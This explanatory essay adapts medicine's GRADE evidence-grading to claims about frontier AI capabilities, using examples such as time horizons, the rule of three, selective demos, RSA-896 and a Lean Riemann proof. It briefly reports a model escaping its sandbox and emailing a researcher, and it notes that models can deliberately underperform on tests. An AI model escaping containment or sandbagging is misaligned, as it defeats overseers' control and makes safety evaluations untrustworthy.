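# Grading the quality of evidence behind claims about frontier AI capabilities

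## How medicine grades evidence

Grading evidence means rating how far a body of research supports a claim. Medicine has done this formally since 1979, and the committees that write treatment guidelines now attach a rating such as "moderate certainty" to the results they rely on. Claims about frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) usually have no such rating. The evidence for them varies widely in strength and includes staged demonstrations, press reports, test scores, surveys, employment records and a few randomized trials. Doctors faced a similar mixture, and their methods for sorting it are the most developed that exist.

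### Kinds of medical study

The simplest evidence about a treatment is the case report, a doctor's account of what happened to one patient. A case series describes several patients. Both can establish that something happened, but they are weak evidence of what a treatment does. They include no untreated patients for comparison, so they can't rule out that the patients would have recovered anyway, and doctors tend to write up the striking cases.

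A study of a treatment's harms can do without a comparison group when untreated people almost never suffer those harms. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a seven-paper guide to rating evidence, gives the example of colonoscopy. Researchers used the records of more than 97,000 people who had the procedure to count hospital admissions in the next 30 days. Bleeding occurred in 1.64 per 1,000 people and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. Because these events almost never happen spontaneously in a given month, the researchers needed no comparison group, and the result is as free of bias as one from a rigorous trial.

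In an observational study, researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, without deciding who gets it. In a cohort study, they follow both groups forward in time. In a case-control study, they start with people who had some outcome and people who did not, then look back at what treatment each group received. The comparison group accounts for patients who would have recovered without treatment, but some other difference between the groups may have produced the result. This problem is called confounding. Several case-control studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and the risk appeared to rise with the amount of coffee people drank. The actual cause was smoking, and coffee appeared to be linked to the cancer because smokers drank more of it and heavy smokers drank the most.

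A randomized trial assigns people by chance to receive a treatment or not. This tends to even out the two groups, including in ways nobody thought to measure, which statistical adjustment in an observational study cannot fully do. Randomization does not remove every bias. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may report feeling better, doctors may care for them differently, and the people who drop out may be the ones doing badly. Researchers therefore try to keep patients, doctors and assessors from knowing who is receiving what, which is called blinding.

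A systematic review uses a planned search to gather all the studies on a question, and often pools their results statistically in a meta-analysis. The planned search guards against reviewers picking only the studies that suit them, but the review offers little protection against flaws the studies share or gaps left by unpublished studies.

### From the first rankings to GRADE

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how far their results can usually be trusted. *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Blunt, 2015) dates the first one to 1979. It came from the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which had to decide what doctors should include in routine check-ups. The task force put randomized trials at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine, published a similar ranking in 1986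 for evidence about drugs against blood clots.

The idea spread with evidence-based medicine, which grew out of clinical epidemiology in the early 1990s. Its founders objected to settling questions by the judgment of senior clinicians or by reasoning from how the body ought to respond. Blunt recounts that they held that any doctor, however eminent, should have to produce trial evidence when challenged. Sackett and colleagues wrote in their textbook: "If the study wasn't randomised, we suggest that you stop reading it".

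In 1998 the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine in Oxford published its Levels of Evidence, which ranked systematic reviews of randomized trials highest. More than thirty rankings had appeared by the end of 1999, and different bodies could give the same study different grades. In 2000 an informal group of researchers began work on a common system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, one aim was to reduce this confusion. The *British Medical Journal* adopted GRADE in its instructions to authors in 2006, and more than 120 organizations have now endorsed it or use it. Guyatt (2025), in *Why Core GRADE is needed*, explains that a shorter version appeared that year because, after two decades, the guidance had become scattered and partly out of date.

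Older evidence hierarchies rank individual studies by design. Raters using GRADE instead judge all the evidence on one outcome together, and study design determines only the starting rating. Some philosophers, including Blunt, reject even this milder form of ranking.

### How a GRADE rating works

The rating expresses certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the true quantity. This definition comes from *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of health care. *What is GRADE?* (BMJ Best Practice, 2017) describes the four levels. At high certainty, the raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and at moderate certainty they think it is probably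 close. At low certainty, the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is.

Raters first write down the four parts of the question: the people, the treatment, the comparison, and the outcome. Evidence from randomized trials then starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers who use a newer tool for judging bias in observational studies may start those studies at high too, but they should normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization, which also brings them to low. Raters can then lower the grade for any of five reasons, each usually worth one level and sometimes two, to a minimum of very low.

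Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers designed or ran the studies. In a review of steroid drugs for pneumonia, three well-conducted trials with 1,288 patients found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.00 day on average. In six weaker trials with 359 patients, the apparent gain was 4.41 days. The reviewers based their conclusion on the better trials alone, so they did not need to lower the rating. When weaker studies dominate the evidence, reviewers cannot do this and usually lower the rating.

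Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Disagreement with a good explanation doesn't count as inconsistency. For example, surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck helps patients who have symptoms and severe narrowing, but appears to harm those with mild narrowing and no symptoms. Reviewers can report a separate result for each group, since a single average would be misleading.

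Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies available to answer it. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, describe how sound evidence can become indirect over time. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and the antibodies worked far less well against it in laboratory tests. The trials were sound, but they had tested the drugs against variants that patients no longer had, so the guideline panel issued a strong recommendation against the drugs. Panels writing about glucose monitors for diabetes face the same problem when devices become obsolete, and must either exclude studies of the old models or give them a lower rating. Evidence can also be indirect because of the comparison treatment. In eight trials, manufacturers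 of newer antipsychotic drugs compared them with an older drug, haloperidol, given at doses well above those recommended. This made the new drugs look better tolerated than they would have against a proper dose.

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, usually because a study had too few patients or events. Raters look at the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, and ask whether the decision would differ between its two ends. The answer depends on what counts as an important effect. In the steroid research, the drugs prevented an estimated 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply three thresholds to this result in *Core GRADE 2*. A panel that cares only whether there is any benefit would not lower the rating, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. A panel that considers 10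 deaths prevented per 1,000 the smallest important effect would lower it, because the true figure could be 6. A panel with a threshold of 5 would not lower it.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Raters cannot see the missing studies, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the results of 74 registered antidepressant trials. It considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published and 11 were published as though they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. Guyatt and colleagues advise raters to suspect publication bias whenever the available studies are all small and companies funded most of them.

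There are also three reasons to raise a rating, nearly always for observational studies. The first is a large effect, because few confounders are strong enough to produce one. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering raising the rating by one level when a treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and by two when it changes the risk fivefold. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies one level. The second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, although the coffee studies showed how a confounder can produce a gradient too. The third is that any remaining confounding works against the result. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still live longer than the rest, the drug is probably more effective than the results suggest. The 2025 core version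 keeps only the first two reasons.

GRADE ratings depend on judgment. BMJ Best Practice, in a text co-written by Gordon Guyatt, one of the system's leading figures, concedes that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, a review on clinical guidelines, is therefore generous in crediting GRADE with making assessment more objective. The procedure does produce a written reason for each step, so a reader who disagrees with a rating can see exactly where.

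### One rating for each outcome

The same studies can be good evidence about one thing and poor evidence about another. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with trials of compression stockings on long flights.

| Outcome | Studies (people) | Result with stockings | Certainty | Reason for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in a deep vein, no symptoms | 9 (2,637) | Risk falls to about a tenth | High | None |
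| Clot in a surface vein | 8 (1,804) | Risk roughly halves | Moderate | Interval includes a small increase in risk |
| Swelling of the legs | 6 (1,246) | 4.7 points lower on a 10-point scale | Low | Unvalidated scale; no blinding |
| Clot with symptoms, clot in the lung, or death | 9 (2,821) | No cases in either group | No rating | No events to compare |

A single grade for "the evidence on flight stockings" would hide most of this. It would also hide that the high rating is for clots that passengers never noticed, and that the trials recorded no cases of the outcomes travelers fear. When a guideline panel needs one overall grade, it usually takes the lowest grade among the outcomes critical to the decision.

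GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, and a weak one means that their choices would vary. The factors that determine strength include certainty, the balance of benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients differ in what they value. A panel might be highly certain that a drug extends life by a few weeks and causes severe nausea, and still recommend it only weakly, because reasonable patients will decide differently. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

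### Surrogate measures and the arrhythmia trial

A surrogate measure is an easily measured stand-in for the outcome people care about. Bone density is used in place of fractures, and the amount of virus in the blood is used in place of the course of an HIV infection. Researchers like surrogates because they change quickly and in every patient, whereas studying deaths and fractures takes years and many patients. But a treatment may improve the surrogate without helping the patient, or even while doing harm.

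The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with many extra beats were known to have a higher risk of sudden death, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Doctors had drugs that did this, but before the trial nobody had established whether patients lived longer as a result.

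The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 2,309 patients first tried the drugs. Only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo, so by the surrogate measure treatment had already succeeded in every patient in the comparison. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 additional deaths for every 1,000 people treated.

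A doctor without a comparison group would have had little chance of noticing the harm, because the heart monitor showed improvement and some deaths were expected in patients who had recently had heart attacks. The usual lesson drawn is that statistics from trials should outrank reasoning from mechanisms, but *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's view that the episode mainly shows how far drug companies' interests had distorted the research.

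On either reading, the surrogate failed to predict survival. GRADE treats surrogates as a form of indirectness, and Guyatt and colleagues lower the rating by one or two levels depending on how likely it is that a change in the surrogate will affect the outcome that matters to patients. Flawless randomized trials showing that the drugs suppressed extra beats would have been rated high as evidence of suppression, but could reasonably have been rated two levels lower, at low, as evidence about survival.

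### Three kinds of validity

Researchers outside medicine often discuss the same weaknesses in terms of validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the difference. The arrhythmia trial had high internal validity because it assigned patients to groups at random and gave the control patients a placebo. GRADE raters assess internal validity mostly as risk of bias.

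External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings, or for other versions of the thing being tested. The trial's investigators wrote that they did not know whether their findings applied to other kinds of patient. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for later extending the warning against flecainide to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data.

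Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or quality it is said to measure. The swelling scale in the stocking trials is a small example, because nobody had checked that its scores tracked actual swelling. The failure with the arrhythmia drugs was different, since the monitors counted extra beats correctly but doctors drew the wrong conclusion from the count. GRADE has no separate heading for construct validity, and the reviewers recorded the unvalidated scale under indirectness. Medicine can treat the matter briefly because many of its outcomes, above all death, do not need interpretation in the way that a score on a test of reasoning or skill does.

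## What a claim about AI can assert, and what would support it

GRADE raters write down the question before they look at the evidence. This step is even more important for claims about AI, because "the model can do X" may mean that a model did X once, that it usually does X, or that people get more done when they use it. Strong evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

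### Six kinds of claim

An existence claim asserts that a system has done, or can do, something at least once. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once withheld a model after it escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and emailed a researcher. Such a claim needs at least one documented case, with records good enough to rule out human help or a mistaken report. A computer-checked proof easily meets this standard. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the checking procedure would wrongly confirm a success 1% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100.

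A reliability claim asserts that a system does something at a stated rate under stated conditions. METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes "time horizons", which measure how long a task would take a skilled person at the point where a model's success rate drops to a given level. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In the formula METR (2026) uses, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. In a January post, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for its original tasks, which were mostly software and research. The same post gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. A reliability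 claim therefore needs at least a margin of error and many attempts on a fair sample of the tasks it covers.

A comparison asserts that one system is better than another. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. To support a comparison, both systems must be measured validly and the difference between them must be larger than the error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that giving both systems the same test in the same way is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. For example, a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

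An effect claim asserts that using AI causes a stated change in some outcome. For example, Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and the company says that its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. The share of code is only a surrogate measure for the speed of research. Evidence for the effect must at least include a comparison with similar people, or the same people, working without AI. Tests of the model alone can't provide that comparison. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them.

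Some claims are about a whole economy or field, such as the claim that AI is costing young people jobs. Supporting that claim requires data that represent young workers in general, and an estimate of what would have happened to them without AI. Results from single firms can't simply be added together, because a firm that becomes faster may take customers from its competitors. A purely descriptive claim about a field needs only the representative data. For instance, Gringras and Salahshoor claim that academic studies of language models tend to test outdated ones. They searched 112,303 records, identified 18,574 papers that tested models, and found a median gap of 10.45 index points between the models tested and the best available at the time. But the gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place and used a model with an index score, so it is much more certain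 that the tested models lag behind than by how much.

An inability claim is a claim that a system cannot do something. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Developers make inability claims to argue that a model is safe to release, and this type of claim is the hardest of the six to support.

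### Why medicine's ranking does not carry over directly

Medical questions are mostly about average effects. A doctor choosing a drug, for example, wants to know how much it changes the risk of death among similar patients. Case reports rank near the bottom as evidence of such effects because patients often recover untreated. An AI system's success at a difficult task can seldom be explained in a similar way, since working programs do not appear spontaneously. One well-recorded case can therefore establish that a capability exists, much as hospital records could establish the harms of colonoscopy without a comparison group.

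The nearest medical equivalent of an inability claim is the claim that a drug does not cause some harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, warns against drawing this conclusion merely because a study recorded no cases, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a model that failed a test. Unlike a rare side effect, however, a success that is rare under ordinary prompts may become routine, because users can search for a prompt that works, then reuse it and pass it on.

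Medicine's ranking of randomized trials above documented cases makes sense for effect claims about AI, but not for every claim. For existence claims, it would underrate documented cases that are already sufficient evidence. It would not help with inability claims either, because a trial in which AI brought no average benefit leaves open whether the model could do the task with better prompts or tools.

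### Matching the claim to the test

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for checking whether a test result supports a claim. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the method to three questions: what is the claim, what did the developers test, and do the two match? In this framework, validity is a matter of how well the evidence supports a particular claim, so a score that strongly supports a narrow claim can be weak evidence for a broader one.

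The first step is to decide whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues then consider five kinds of validity: construct, external, content, criterion and consequential. Content validity is how fully the test covers everything relevant, and criterion validity is how well scores agree with an accepted standard or predict later results. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score.

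Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel (2025) describes in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* how Anthropic presented a GPQA score of 87% as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning" when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims that someone might make from a high score.

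The narrowest claim is that AI can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. The test measures this ability directly, so only content validity and external validity need much attention. Experts wrote the questions and do far better on them than non-experts, which is good evidence that the questions require specialized knowledge. But the test may omit some subfields, and the GPQA paper did not compare the results with those of other multiple-choice science tests.

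The wider claim that AI can answer graduate-level science questions in general also needs evidence of criterion validity, for example that models with higher GPQA scores do better on real graduate exams. The GPQA paper compared models with human experts but did not check whether scores predicted performance elsewhere.

The broadest claim is that AI has general reasoning abilities that go beyond human specialties. Reasoning is a construct, so supporting this claim requires showing that the questions cover its main parts, that scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and that the test separates reasoning from knowledge or memorized answers. Salaudeen and colleagues found all of this unclear or untested, but they used only the evidence in the GPQA paper, so later studies could fill some of the gaps. Fuller support would need what psychologists call a nomological network, a map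 of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to things that tests can measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should not attribute reasoning to models without one. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no explicit network of this kind exists for AI.

The framework leaves a lot to judgment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate 19 studies of properties that could make AI hard to control, such as strategic deception. Three authors rated each study independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study had high external validity, and the team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the evidence, not the probability of losing control. For situational awareness,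 roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, the verdict was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring made it "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

### What it means for a model to have a capability

Even a well-chosen test records only how a model performed, while the claim is usually about what the model can do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from a definition they think most researchers assume, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the settings that control how the model chooses its words. A model may therefore have an ability and still fail a test run under other conditions, just as an expert on forged vases may miss a fake in bad light.

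Harding and Sharadin argue that even reliable success may be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. BERT, an early language model, similarly did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, but it relied on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

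Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Varying the question is one way to test whether the output is directed at the task. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and changing "what is" to "what is the sum of" should not. The model that always answers 57 fails the first of these tests.

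This definition separates refusal from inability. Training a model to decline harmful requests mostly affects how often it attempts them, and unusual prompts can often bring the behavior back. Harding and Sharadin concede that a perfect version of this training would be a problem for the definition. If no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but the definition might still credit the model with it.

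*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) ties the concept more closely to test results, defining a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. Under this definition, it takes repeated failures on similar formal mathematics problems, rather than one wrong answer, to establish a weakness. The definition is useful to developers looking for weak spots, but less suited to questions of safety, where one unusual prompt that works may be enough to cause harm. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under a single set of conditions can demonstrate a capability, but showing that a model lacks it requires ruling out success under every set.

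### What failed attempts can show

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which has appeared in medical writing since 1975. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug-safety staff to use it when trials record no cases of a suspected harm.

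| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound on success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

A hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 3%. At that rate, someone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The calculation often doesn't apply to the zeros in developers' reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several of these. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither number can simply be used as n. A hundred runs of one task might all fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool, and would then provide little more information than one run.

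Clean results also become weaker evidence as the behavior gets rarer. Kaur considers a test of 520 harmful requests in which the model never gives a harmful answer. This result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence for the lower of those two rates.

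More attempts cannot solve the problem of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance. The p in the formula describes a model together with one way of testing it. If someone finds a better prompt, p changes and the old bound no longer applies. METR (2024) points out that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds that models can deliberately underperform. Kaur likewise concludes that a run of failures, however long, is almost no evidence that a model is incapable under any elicitation.

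Published research often leaves out information a reader needs to judge a claim about AI. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

Failure to elicit a capability is better evidence of its absence when the method would probably have worked on a capable model. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A single failure then shifts the odds ninefold toward safety, as much as a clean result on roughly 4,400 ordinary test prompts in the rare-harm example. Those percentages are hard to know. Researchers could estimate them by trying the procedure on models whose abilities they know, though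 a new model might respond differently.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a full inability argument requires. Testers first identify ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, then design easier "proxy" tasks that any model capable of the harm should be able to do. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at the tasks), and there must be good reason to think that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability. The testers must also be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people who will use the model. The inability must last as long as the model is in use, even if the developer modifies the model.

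Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 fell well short of this. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic had few failures left to cite. According to METR, which reviewed the claim, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Their answers are evidence of how the model performed in their own work at the time, but they don't establish a limit on what other people might achieve with better tools.

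## Demonstrations, company announcements and press reports

The public usually first hears of a new AI ability through a demonstration, a company announcement or a news story. Any of these can be good evidence that a system has done something at least once. They are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because somebody has chosen which successes to publish.

### Selective demonstrations

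A demonstration shows that a system did something once, so it is comparable to a doctor's case report. Companies tend to show successful runs, just as doctors tend to write up striking cases. Unlike a doctor, a company can also run its system repeatedly until it gets a success worth filming.

Suppose a system succeeds at a task one time in ten, and its developer films 20 independent attempts and releases only the best. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For a system that succeeds nine times in ten, the chance is practically 100%. A successful film is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely to exist with the better system (1 ÷ 0.88), so it should barely change a viewer's opinion of which system made it.

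| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 1 attempt | In 20 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

Viewers can learn more from the number of attempts than from the quality of the film. The same film would be much better evidence if the developer had announced beforehand that it would make only one attempt, because a success would be nine times as likely from the good system as from the poor one. If the developer announced three attempts and all succeeded, the evidence would favor the good system by 9³, or 729 to 1.

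An honest video of a system completing a task shows that the system can do it at least some of the time, even if the video was heavily selected. But some videos are not honest records. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live video and speech. The company later confirmed that it had given the model still images and written prompts. The model's answers were real, but it produced them under different conditions from those the video appeared to show.

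### Outputs that anyone can check

Selecting the best outputs weakens the evidence far less when anyone can check them. A correct answer to a hard problem is still correct even if the system failed a thousand times before finding it.

Readers can check the reported factors of RSA-896 without having to trust the people who found them. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to make a key. In 2001 the company RSA Security published RSA-896, a product of two such primes, as a challenge. It has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which Stephen Weis of Anthropic found using Claude on September 19, 2026. Readers can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits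 as RSA-896. A computer can multiply the full numbers almost instantly.

RSA Security had chosen the number 25 years earlier, so the researchers could not have picked one that was easy to factor. *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* describes a paper whose title announced the factoring of a 2,048-bit number, which would have been a much greater feat. The factors were correct, but its researchers had used specially chosen numbers whose two factors were almost identical. In one case the larger factor, p, was only 6 more than the smaller factor, q. The product is then q(q + 6), which equals (q + 3)² − 9, so anyone can find the factors by adding 9 and taking a square root.

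No one can tell from the factors of RSA-896 what it took to find them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or the computing one graphics processor would do in 30 years. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on these processors and managed the jobs on up to 2,048 of them. The work did not meaningfully speed up the underlying algorithm, so it supports a claim about engineering but is little evidence that Claude can discover new ways to break codes. RSA-2048, a size in common use, is still out of reach of ordinary computers, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

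The factors also don't show how much Weis contributed, or how often Claude would manage a similar job for someone who knew less about cryptography. An effect claim, such as that Claude made the work faster, would also require a comparison with engineers doing the same job without it. The team that factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020 needed about 2,700 core-years of computing on tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). But they used ordinary processors, so that figure can't be compared directly with one in GPU-years.

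A correct output may not show whether AI was involved. Sixteen days before Weis's result, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of another challenge number, RSA-260. Anyone could confirm the factor with one division, but reports differed on whether he had used AI. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had seemingly used none, while noting conflicting accounts from Devin, Cognition's AI agent. Lu claimed to have used "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. The magazine guessed that he had tried primes at random, which cannot be right, since there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. kjfriedo's later report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors and AI agents. Lu estimated that the job took 13.5 GPU-years, worth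 about $400,000 at market prices, although it ran on spare capacity. At the same price per GPU-year, RSA-896 would have cost around $900,000.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a much larger result, and checking it took more work. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The release included a four-page note but no conventional paper.

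A Lean proof can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with its logic. The code might prove a different statement from the one people care about, or it might assume something that it should prove. The first version of one earlier amateur attempt, for instance, merely defined the hypothesis where it should have proved it. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

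- Experts had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted the reasoning. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

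Individual mathematicians ran many of the same checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of release that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this the next day and ran a separate checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run the checks. The result still does not depend on Anthropic, because a checker's output is the same whoever starts it, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

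The checks establish that the proof is correct, but they do not explain it or measure Claude's contribution. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still left unproved 13 steps that the Lean version proves in full. The Lean communities congratulated Alpöge in their statement and did not mention Claude. Alpöge has said that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof supports the existence claim that Claude can help prove a famous conjecture when it works with an expert in the field. It is weaker evidence about what Claude would do alone or for someone who could not judge which ideas were promising.

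A proof checker also gives the same result whether the search took one attempt or ten thousand. In another AI mathematics project, all 650 ideas from the first round failed. The system wrote 31 million tokens (fragments of words), mostly while searching, but the paper was only about 35 pages long. To estimate a success rate, readers would need to know about the failed searches and every other problem the researchers gave the system.

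### The Claude Mythos announcement

Most announcements mix results that outsiders can check with others that they must take on trust. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from general release. One write-up for a general audience repeated a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack in 1% of attempts and Mythos did so in 72%.

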